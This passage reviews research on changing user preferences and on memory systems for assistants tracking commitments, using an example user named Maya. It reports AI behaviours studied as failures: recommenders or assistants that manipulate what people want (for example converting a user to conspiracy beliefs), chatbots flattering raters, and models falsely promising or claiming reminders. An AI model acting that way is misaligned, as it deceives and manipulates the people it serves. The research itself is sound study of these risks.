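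| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Sessions in the last two rows are equally long, but the user gains nothing from one and 10 from the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even if it wants to benefit its users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero benefit. If p rises any further, the user quits.

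Engagement isn't always misleading, though. When content that is harder to stop consuming is also more enjoyable, longer sessions can come with greater benefit, up to a point. The model also defines system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Many people would accept that for crisps, but it is an assumption about what is good for a person, and no data on their behaviour could establish it.

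Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the gap between behaviour and stated preferences on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

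| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's algorithm compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |

Users therefore liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, but liked its political choices less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, at least, more time on the site did not mean users got more of what they said they wanted.

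The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore has drawbacks too, since they may ask for a one-sided view. Results from so few tweets can't establish what a platform could achieve by ranking everything this way. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the researchers didn't follow them over time.

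If Maya's assistant learned only from what she tapped at 17:20, it would learn to show her train times. It would do better to also give some weight to what she said at breakfast, but then it would have to decide what to do when the two conflict.

### An assistant that can change what people want

An assistant can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to please without them. She would end up satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified by the change.

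The researchers extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made step by step. The usual version has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function R, which scores each step. Theirs, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of states of mind that the person could be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T now describes how the AI's actions change both the situation and the person's state of mind. The same action can score well under one reward function and badly under another. If no way of behaving is best under all of them, the designer has to decide which ones count, and the paper compares eight ways to do this.

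| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in an old preference or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Rules out improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
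| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
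| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

An AI that maximises real-time reward can increase that reward by changing what the person wants. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he rates it at −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and then rates each further one at +100. His total rating becomes positive at the third step, so an AI planning at least that far ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

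Using Bob's final preferences is even riskier. His initial dislike no longer counts, so changing his mind raises the AI's reward even if the AI plans only one step ahead. The researchers compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater or sounding more certain than it should.

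An AI that serves only a person's initial preferences will act to preserve them. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and if he loses interest by chance, it will draw him back in. Asking him about his preferences every month may not help, because he'll keep giving the answer that the AI has helped to preserve.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI serving this ambition would push him into a life that he then hates, and keep him there.

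Maya's assistant could go wrong in similar ways. If it maximised her satisfaction at each moment, or at 21:00, it might tell her on the train that her father will surely manage until tomorrow. She would have a more pleasant evening, and a reversal she would otherwise have regretted would look like a change of mind. If it served only the preferences she had at breakfast, it would help her resist taking the early train, but it might also keep pressing her to swim every Tuesday for months after she had lost interest.

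Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix. An AI that looks only one step ahead can't plan slow manipulation, but it may choose clickbait because it can't foresee the loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows influence only if no version of the person would be worse off than without the AI. In Bob's case, only inaction passes this test. The test also covers only versions of the user, so in Maya's case it would leave out her father, who may be worse off even if every version of her is content.

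These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The researchers also assume that the AI already knows every version's preferences and how they change. In their view, this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between versions remains hard even with perfect knowledge. They add that people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it, so an assistant may also be able to make acceptable compromises.

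### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have disagreed more about how an assistant should respond to changing preferences than about whether preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps create preferences as well as reveal them. On this view, an assistant that does everything its users ask may still be failing them, because it may have shaped what they ask for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, where an AI that closely follows today's preferences may also affect how social norms develop.

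*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical approach, replacing the single fixed objective of an ordinary assistance game with a set of goals that can grow and shrink. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then add "don't buy dairy" when the assistant asks about other requirements. A language model proposes goals from the conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In tests with simulated users, this worked better than giving the model the whole conversation without a separate list of goals.

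Such a list would make it easier to notice that Maya had dropped or added a goal. But the reward in this game is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies, which resembles real-time reward. An assistant trained to maximise it could earn more reward by encouraging people to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. Ma and colleagues don't train their assistant that way, so their tests don't show whether this would happen.

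An assistant also should not treat every inconsistent answer as a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

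Some of these differences arose within a single session, where a real change of values is unlikely. But models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew, so some people may have changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, the models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher than for stable participants. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are poor evidence of how and why people change. Someone who comes to use fewer facts may have worked out what matters to them, or may just be tired of the task.

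A person may also act inconsistently because they are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve with practice. It proves that some methods can recover the person's preferences under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. Mistakes become rarer as a person learns, but a lasting temptation may not fade, so watching a tempted person for longer may not help an assistant infer their preferences.

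### Weak will, changed values or a mistaken model

Suppose that on ten different days Maya says at breakfast that she will swim after work, but takes the early train instead. Three explanations fit her behaviour. She may want to swim but keep giving in to temptation. She may no longer want to swim and be slow to admit it. Or the assistant's model may be missing something, such as a shoulder injury she hasn't mentioned.

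Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R. Maya's ten train rides fit a person who wants exactly what she does at each moment and chooses perfectly. They also fit a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex, or one who wants the opposite and always makes the worst choice. All three explanations predict the same future behaviour, so further observation can't separate them.

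Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A realistic account of Maya's memory, habits and temptations would take much longer to write down than "she wants whatever she does". Reversing both the wants and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The argument depends on a reasonable way of measuring simplicity, and how to measure it is unsettled.

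In practice, people often agree about when someone is acting against their own wishes. The researchers infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and conclude that an assistant needs such assumptions too. Evans and colleagues built some into their work, such as the assumption that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. Another assumption is that Maya is sincere in what she says at breakfast. These assumptions may be sensible, but her behaviour alone can't confirm them.

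An assistant may not be able to infer someone's preferences from their behaviour even if it knows exactly how they discount. In the gym example, a naive person would buy a membership and not use it if the benefits of exercise were worth between 27 and 32. Suppose the assistant advises this person as if they discounted consistently, multiplying each reward by 0.6 for every step of delay. It should recommend the membership if the benefits are worth 31 but not if they are worth 28, even though the person behaves the same way in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove a stronger result for people who sometimes choose at random. Even if an observer knew the exact probability of every choice, more than one set of preferences would fit, and these could call for different advice.

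How far an assistant should trust its own inferences also depends on whether its model of the person is correct. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers the person's preferences from those orders and acts on them. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the second robot's model is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it may do worse.

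They also found that early disobedience may be a warning sign. With one common method of inference, a robot with a good model should almost always follow the first order it receives, so a robot that would disobey that order is probably missing something. If Maya's assistant concluded from its first evening with her that she didn't mean what she said about swimming, it should first consider that its model may be wrong.

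An assistant can learn more by intervening and seeing how the person responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that some users with biases look the same as users without them, however long a system watches their actions. When the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does, the system can tell biased users from unbiased ones by intervening. Maya's assistant could mention the pharmacy's closing time, which would change her route if she had it wrong but probably not if she was giving in to temptation. It could also ask her at breakfast, at 17:20 and at 21:00 to choose between swimming and the train.

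But questions can influence people too. If the assistant asks Maya every evening whether she regrets missing her swim, she may begin to regret it. Even if her answers do show a reversal, they don't determine whether the assistant should follow her preference at breakfast or her preference at the station. She could decide that herself for the swim, perhaps by telling the assistant to hold her to the plan for a month and then ask again.

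## How do language-model assistants keep track of what a person has undertaken?

Suppose Maya does tell her assistant to hold her to the swim for a month. The assistant has to remember that instruction throughout. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, doesn't do this on its own because it works only from the text it receives each time it runs, called its context. Developers can put a person's whole history into the context, but models tend to miss details in very long texts. Most memory systems therefore store the history separately and search it for the few passages that seem relevant now.

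### Why the right memory is hard to find

The usual search converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks stored passages by how similar their lists are to the current passage's list. As the first section described, this can miss a forgotten intention, because passing a shop doesn't resemble running out of milk.

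The same thing can happen when a person does ask a question. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy, then asks a month later where to take the team for dinner. The two messages share almost no words, but the answer depends on the allergy.

Xu and colleagues measured how often such searches fail on CPMBench, the benchmark they built for ProMemAgent. An assistant had to search 199 earlier events for the one in which an intention arose. A standard embedding search included that event in its top ten results for 21% of intentions, and a keyword search did so for 20%. Ten events picked at random would have included it about 5% of the time.

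The problem may be less severe in ordinary conversation. Groff had a language model write 48 dialogues in which someone mentions a commitment and later has an opportunity to act on it. An embedding search ranked the commitment in the bottom half of the dialogue in only 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second. That is a lenient standard, though, and even in the easier dialogues the search put the commitment in the top five only 55% of the time. The people in these dialogues also stated their commitments, whereas an assistant has to infer many of the commitments in CPMBench from what it sees.

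A search can also find the right memory at the wrong time. In one simulated test, a user had to call an insurance desk at a set hour. Two memory systems, A-Mem and T-Mem, found the instruction whenever something related came up, and the agents using them proposed the call too early. After the user cancelled the call, both systems kept the instruction, and the agent using A-Mem proposed the call again. The search could find text about insurance but could not check whether the call was due or still wanted.

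### A list of pending intentions

To check that, an assistant needs a list of what remains to be done. Assistants kept such lists before they were built on language models. Autominder, the reminder system described earlier, kept an elderly person's daily plan, and PExA, which SRI International developed in the 2000s, helped office workers manage their to-do lists and calendars.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO-MEMORY, which has a language model build and maintain the list. The insurance call was part of the paper's test. Each record has an identifier and four other parts, shown here with illustrative entries for Maya.

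| Part of the record | Prescription | Swim |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Her father has his tablets | Maya swims |
| Condition | She has left work and the pharmacy is open | She has finished work on a Tuesday |
| Once or recurring | Once | Recurring |
| Evidence | The conversation at breakfast | Her instruction to the assistant |

To create a record, the model must cite a new observation that supports it. The assistant's available actions don't count as support, so a button for ordering medicine isn't a sign that Maya wants to order any. If she gave no condition, the model leaves that part of the record blank.

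The record then stays on the list even if no one mentions the errand again. If Maya's father calls at noon and they agree she will go tomorrow, PRO-MEMORY keeps the original objective and condition and adds a reference to the call. The model reads both conversations the next time it considers the errand. PRO-MEMORY normally discards old observations to save space, but it keeps those that support a pending intention.

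When something new happens, the model picks out up to eight intentions that the event might affect. It reads the earlier evidence for each intention separately from the new observation, because knowing what Maya intends doesn't show that now is the time to act on it. It then reaches one of five judgements.

| Judgement | When the model should choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The intention is open and its moment has come | Maya leaves work at 17:20 |
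| Observe | The assistant can look up a missing fact | It isn't clear whether the prescription is ready |
| Wait | The moment hasn't come | Maya mentions her father at lunch |
| Satisfied | There is evidence that the objective has been met | A receipt arrives from the pharmacy |
| Invalidated | The person has withdrawn the objective | Her father tells her not to bother |

The model first decides whether to act, then how to help. At 17:20 it might remind Maya about the closing time or, if the pharmacy has begun offering deliveries, suggest a delivery. The assistant may also propose actions that aren't based on the list, and these take priority if it can do only a few things at once. A final check can block an action but can't add one.

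PRO-MEMORY then updates the list according to what the assistant did. In Bei and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after approval. A discussion about revisions is related to the request but isn't an approval, so the agent waits. When the approval arrives, the agent shares the slides and removes the request from the list so that it won't share them again.

This rule works less well for reminders. If the assistant reminds Maya at 17:25 and she swipes the message away without reading it, PRO-MEMORY still removes the prescription from the list, because the assistant has acted on a one-time intention. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that acting on an intention doesn't prove that the person's objective has been met. This distinction is very important when a person has to carry out the task, though it hardly matters when the agent does.

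### How much the list helps

On PM-Bench, a simulated week of delayed tasks, PRO-MEMORY scored 0.76 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The same model scored 0.52 without a memory system. The score is an F1, which penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary ones:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tasks the agent did when they were due, FP the number it did when they weren't due, and FN the number it didn't do when they were due. The table also includes an ordinary similarity search and RWM, an earlier system in which a second agent watches the work and inserts reminders.

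| Memory system | F1 | Tasks done on time | False alarms in 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 43% | 18 |
| Similarity search | 0.66 | 60% | 17 |
| RWM | 0.73 | 64% | 7 |
| PRO-MEMORY | 0.76 | 70% | 8 |

PRO-MEMORY did much better than no memory but only slightly better than RWM. Part of that small lead came from feedback on its decisions, which only PRO-MEMORY received after each simulated day. In repeated runs with three language models, its average lead over the best other system was 3.9 points out of 100 with this feedback and 1.9 without it.

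The list itself also contributed little. When the researchers made PRO-MEMORY discard its pending intentions at every new event, its score fell by only about two points. The model could probably still find the original instructions in its context, but an assistant that runs for months couldn't rely on that. The references to evidence mattered more, at least for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing them with the most recent observations lowered its score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms.

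*Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) describes a system that leaves less to the language model. Its Prospective Intention Store records each intention's trigger, action and status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary program code checks dates and updates the statuses. The model handles narrower tasks, such as determining whether a new message changes an existing intention. If the message does, the model can reschedule the intention, replace its action or cancel it.

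The store raised DeepSeek-Chat's PM-Bench score from 67.7 to 82.9 out of 100. It raised the score of Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, from 4.2 to 66.2. Similarity search had helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score to 46.5 and caused many false alarms by bringing up outdated notes. These results don't show whether the store is better than PRO-MEMORY, because the researchers used different language models.

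Changes of plan remained difficult even with the store. DeepSeek-Chat missed 22% of the tasks that depended on a rescheduled, replaced or cancelled instruction, and Gemma-E2B missed 78%. These percentages are rough. Every rate Zhao and Wu report for such tasks is a multiple of one ninth, so there were probably only nine tasks.

### Writing the cue in advance

PM-Bench gives the agent explicit instructions, whereas ProMemAgent is for intentions that people may never state, such as replacing the oat milk. It first turns recordings from a wearable camera and microphone, along with notifications from the person's phone, into text. Each moment becomes an event with a time and a description.

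A language model then summarises each event and extracts up to three facts. For each fact, it describes up to two cues, which are future situations where the fact might matter, and can add a time or a range of times. From the conversation at breakfast, it might extract that Maya's father needs his tablets today. The cues might be "Maya leaves work" and "Maya is near a pharmacy", with a time range ending at 18:00.

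These cues change what the search compares. An ordinary search gives each past event this score:

score(event) = sim(present scene, event)

Here sim measures how similar two embeddings are. ProMemAgent's cue search instead uses the best match among the cues written for the event:

score(event) = max sim(present scene, cue)

The street outside Maya's office resembles the cue "Maya leaves work", even though it doesn't resemble her breakfast. The search still depends on similarity, so it works only if the model predicted roughly the right situation when it stored the event. A cue with a time attached can also retrieve its event at that time. By default, ProMemAgent retrieves two events by ordinary search and eight by their cues.

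The system also needs to track what has happened since a person made a commitment. When a new event arrives, the system selects the eight stored facts that seem most closely related to it. The language model then determines whether the event continues or changes any of those facts, and links it to the ones it does. If Maya is at the pharmacy counter at lunchtime with her father's tablets, the model should link that event to the conversation at breakfast. A search at 17:20 would then retrieve both.

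Finally, a second language model, called the reasoner, reads the present scene, the retrieved events and a short profile of the person. If the person can act now on an unresolved intention, the reasoner writes a message. Otherwise it writes nothing.

### Four versions of the same day

CPMBench tests whether an assistant checks all of this. It has 1,000 instances, made from 250 scenarios with four versions each. Every version has 200 events, and on average about 115 events separate the start of an intention from the moment when the assistant must decide whether to speak. The versions of a scenario are identical except for the events that determine the right answer. For Maya, they might look like this:

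| Version | What differs | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Maya promises to collect the tablets and can still go | Speak |
| Negative | She makes the promise, but at the final event she can't act on it | Stay silent |
| State change | She collects the tablets at lunchtime | Stay silent |
| No formation | Breakfast passes without any promise | Stay silent |

An assistant that mentioned tablets whenever Maya left work would get the positive version right and fail at least two of the others. This makes the benchmark a better test than one in which every day has something to remember.

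Xu and colleagues trained ProMemAgent's reasoner on 60% of the scenarios and tested the agent on the other 40%. They compared it with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, which received the complete history.

| System | Intentions it helped with | False detections | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with similarity search | 19.5% | 6.3% | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with the whole history | 77.2% | 24.0% | 65.5 |
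| ProMemAgent | 66.7% | 4.3% | 75.2 |
| ProMemAgent without links | 66.7% | 14.7% | 65.9 |
| ProMemAgent without situation cues | 32.5% | 2.7% | 46.8 |

A false detection means the assistant spoke when it should have stayed silent. With the whole history, GPT-5.4 helped with more intentions than ProMemAgent, but it spoke unnecessarily more than five times as often. The better choice for a user depends on how much harm a missed intention does compared with an unwanted message.

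Removing the links did not change how many intentions ProMemAgent helped with, but raised the agent's false detections from 4.3% to 14.7%. Without the links, it often found the moment when an intention arose but missed the later event that resolved it. For resolved intentions, it retrieved both in 72% of cases with the links and 38% without them.

Much of ProMemAgent's advantage over GPT-5.4 came from training the reasoner on similar problems. In a further test, the researchers left three of the eight everyday categories, which include shopping and health, out of the training. On these three, ProMemAgent's small model had an F1 of 38.4 with the whole history, 52.6 with ProMemAgent's memory, and 74.0 with both memory and training. GPT-5.4 had 66.9. Memory alone helped considerably but still left the small model well behind GPT-5.4.

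The main benchmark supplies written descriptions of each scene. With real or synthesised video and audio instead, ProMemAgent's F1 fell to 65.5 and GPT-5.4's to 55.2. ProMemAgent's score dropped by 20 points without the video and by five without the audio. Maya's promise would probably depend more on audio, since a camera at breakfast might show only two people eating.

Writing cues in advance has also helped with answering questions. T-Mem does this for conversations, so the allergy in the earlier example might be stored with the cue "choosing a restaurant for the team". Guo and colleagues report that T-Mem correctly answered 75% of a set of questions that share little wording with the relevant memory, compared with 49% for the best earlier system. But T-Mem doesn't track whether an intention is still open, so it kept the cancelled insurance call.

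### The life cycle of a stored commitment

A stored commitment can change in several ways before it ends. The table shows how each system's published rules would apply to things that might happen to Maya's errand.

| What happens | PRO-MEMORY | Prospective Intention Store | ProMemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her father agrees that she can go tomorrow | Adds the call as evidence | Changes the trigger to tomorrow | Links the call to the promise |
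| Her father tells her not to bother | Removes the errand | Marks it cancelled | Links the message to the promise |
| She collects the tablets at lunchtime | Removes the errand | Has no separate step, so would have to cancel it | Links the visit to the promise |
| She ignores a reminder | Has already removed the errand | Has already marked it done | Leaves it unresolved |
| She privately decides not to go | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

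The last row shows the same problem that arose in the model of commitment statuses, where a person decided something without saying so and left no evidence of the decision. Better record-keeping can't solve this problem. The ignored reminder is easier to fix, because a designer could add a status for "reminded but not yet done".

*When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes software on older robots that could hold a request to bring Bob a bottle until the robot found Bob. The software generally couldn't recognise that a task had become unnecessary, and it sometimes forgot tasks just because time had passed. The paper recommends recording a task's purpose as well as its trigger, and specifying which events would complete, cancel or expire it, or call for a question. If Maya's brother delivers their father's tablets, an assistant that stored the purpose "her father has his tablets" could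 recognise that her errand was unnecessary, whereas one that stored only "go to the pharmacy at 17:20" would still send her there.

*How do people plan digitally* (2026) examined task histories from a planning app and found that most tasks didn't go straight from creation to recorded completion. People rescheduled some and left others unresolved. An unfinished task in such an app is therefore weak evidence of whether its owner has given it up or still means to do it.

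Keeping the record after a commitment ends also helps. Groff's ledger marks a commitment as resolved but never deletes it, so the assistant can stop raising it and still have a record of it. If Maya's father asks next week who cancelled the errand, the assistant can still find out.

### Who can cancel

An assistant also has to consider who is cancelling a commitment. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in a simulated workplace chat. A language model promised an employee that it would book a room or send a report once a certain condition held. Someone then tried to cancel the request. Under the researchers' rules, only the employee, someone the employee had named or someone authorised by company policy could cancel it. A manager had no such right by default.

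Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the task in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. It acknowledged her message, then acted anyway when the condition was met a few turns later. Larger models rarely did this, but they often dropped the task when a colleague with no right to cancel it told them to. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Giving the larger models a written policy on who could cancel largely corrected this.

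Wei and colleagues then gave some models extra information to see which mistakes it would prevent. Telling them who was owed the promise made them less likely to obey the wrong person, but they needed to know whether the promise was still open to stop carrying out cancelled tasks. When the models kept their own ledgers of commitments, four out of five stopped carrying out cancelled tasks. For GPT-6 Luna, a ledger raised the share of fully correct responses from 49% with the policy alone to 83%.

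These results support storing both the status of a commitment and the person it is owed to. PRO-MEMORY and the Prospective Intention Store have no separate place to record that person. If Maya's brother wrote "don't bother with the prescription", these systems might treat the errand as cancelled, although only her father can release her from it. Her brother might be passing on her father's decision, so the assistant should check with her brother or her father before dropping the errand.

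### Reminders that will never come

A record is of little use if nothing prompts the assistant to act on it. Many chatbots run only when a user writes to them, so one that answers "I'll remind you at 17:20" may have no way of doing so. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 293 requests for later help, such as reminders and callbacks. Four fairly small models had no tools for this and no information about their limits. In 46% of their responses, they promised something they couldn't do or claimed to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it judged its own answers.

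Telling the small models that they ran only when a user wrote to them cut these failures by nearly half. This information made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because they often promised a reminder without using the tool to set one. Tang and colleagues found such promises in every model they tested. A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite faulty ones removed more failures than written rules did, and the model refused fewer requests it could have met.

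An assistant that promises a reminder but fails to schedule it can leave a person worse off than if it had promised nothing. If Maya believes her phone will remind her about the prescription, she has less reason to write a note or ask her brother to call. The system should therefore confirm a reminder only after the scheduler has accepted it.

### From screenshots to long-term goals

The systems above track particular tasks, but people also have aims that last for years and are rarely complete. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempo, which infers such aims from screenshots of a person's computer. The researchers call these aims strivings, psychologist Robert Emmons's term for goals that a person keeps returning to. Tempo builds up to strivings in stages, which the paper illustrates with one team member's computer use.

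| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Something that happens on the screen | Browsing search results for classical music |
| Action | Several operations with one purpose | Watching classical performances |
| Activity | Actions that recur for the same reason | Managing homesickness through music, food, news and family messages |
| Striving | A long-term aim behind several activities | Keeping up cultural and family ties while living abroad |

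The person first answers twelve questions about matters such as their roles, daily routine and recent life changes, none of which ask directly about their goals. A language model then describes the screenshots and groups the descriptions level by level. It groups operations into actions by purpose, so one action can span several apps. It groups actions into activities by meaning and timing, and treats an activity as provisional until it recurs. It then proposes strivings and checks them for duplicates and overly broad aims.

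The person can then rewrite a description, move an activity to another striving, merge two entries or remove one. For example, Tempo classified a researcher's messages about ethics approval and paper logistics as an effort to build a professional network. The researcher opened the activity, saw that its evidence was only administrative work, and removed it. Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two of the strivings. It keeps such corrections when it analyses new screenshots.

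Knowing a person's strivings can change the help an assistant offers. When the same researcher was looking at a service for monitoring family members' health and safety, an assistant without the strivings suggested comparing products or bookmarking the page. When given them, the assistant suggested setting aside half an hour to finish choosing and then telling the researcher's parents about it. The second suggestion seems more useful, but this was a demonstration by one of Tempo's creators, not a test.

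The week-long study began with 19 people, but five didn't finish or produced too little data. The remaining 14 then rated the accuracy of the strivings that Tempo had inferred, on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated 80% of the strivings at least +1, and the average rating was 1.25.

A version of Tempo without the levels or the twelve answers was rated almost as accurate, at 79%, so the accuracy ratings don't show that the levels were necessary. The levels did make the whole set of strivings more representative of what people were working towards, by 0.72 points on the same scale. The answers improved the ratings of individual strivings by 0.29 points, but they also caused some mistakes. One participant objected to a striving about becoming a software engineer, a career they weren't pursuing.

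People also preferred editing strivings with the levels visible, by nearly a point on average. They could see which activities had led to each striving instead of searching through screenshots. The two editing screens also showed different strivings, so the visible levels may not explain the whole difference. Two of the 14 people preferred the screenshots, partly because they were simpler.

### Why watching isn't enough

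Sapkota and colleagues argue that observation alone can't establish what someone's long-term goals are, because the same behaviour can serve different ones. A person who compares house prices and looks up schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. More screenshots of the same searches wouldn't necessarily show which. This is a practical case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which several sets of preferences fit the same behaviour.

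Observation also misses parts of people's lives and can change what they do. The strivings Tempo identified skewed towards work because it recorded only laptop activity, while participants described relationships and health as central to their goals. One participant reported working harder than usual during the study, and another blocked WhatsApp. An assistant that learned from such a week might mistake how people wanted to appear for how they normally live.

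But people can't always supply the missing goal themselves. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted several alternatives to choose from. Others accepted flattering descriptions without looking at the evidence. People often find vague, pleasant descriptions of themselves convincing, so their approval is weaker evidence of Tempo's accuracy than it seems. A week is also too short to show whether the strivings last.

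### Goals learned by asking

Ma and colleagues rely on conversation instead. Their method for Open-Universe Assistance Games, called GOOD, uses plain sentences, such as "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", to record the changing list of goals described earlier. A language model estimates which set of goals the person is likely to have.

In one version of GOOD, the model compares pairs of possible sets and chooses the more likely one. The winner of a comparison gets two points for winning, and the loser gets two for losing. If both seem likely, each gets one winning point, and if neither does, each gets one losing point. The program then estimates how often a set would win:

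estimated win rate = (winning points + 1) / (winning points + losing points + 2)

The assistant acts on a set if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance, a measure of uncertainty, is low enough. A set that wins its first two comparisons has an estimate of 5/6, or 0.83, so the assistant keeps asking questions or considers other sets. A third win raises it to 7/8, or 0.88, which is enough. The estimate measures how consistently the language model favours a set of goals, not the probability that the person has them.

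Human judges gave 75% of the available marks to shopping baskets chosen with this version of GOOD, and 65% to those chosen by an assistant that had the whole conversation but no list of goals. For a simulated household robot, the scores were 63% and 44%. Keeping a list increased the average time per shopping task from 3.9 to 5.6 minutes. With another language model, a simpler way of ranking goals took 43 minutes and did no better than having no list.

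Since the goals are ordinary sentences, a user could read the list and correct it, much as Tempo's participants corrected their strivings. Ma and colleagues haven't yet tested this. Their experiments used simulated users with written profiles that stated what each one wanted. Real users may be less clear about what they want, as the Tempo study showed, or may forget to mention it.

An assistant needs a different mix of watching and asking to learn about Maya's errand than to learn about her longer-term aims. Tempo might infer from a few weeks of messages and searches that she is trying to look after her father, and she could confirm or correct that. It would be less likely to detect a promise she made once, at breakfast, away from her computer. ProMemAgent could detect the promise if she wore a microphone, but it would also record her father, who may not have agreed to that. She could also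 tell the assistant, "I've promised Dad I'll collect his prescription today." That would make clear what she had undertaken and for whom, as long as she remembered to say it.

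## How often do current models miss a commitment or raise one wrongly?

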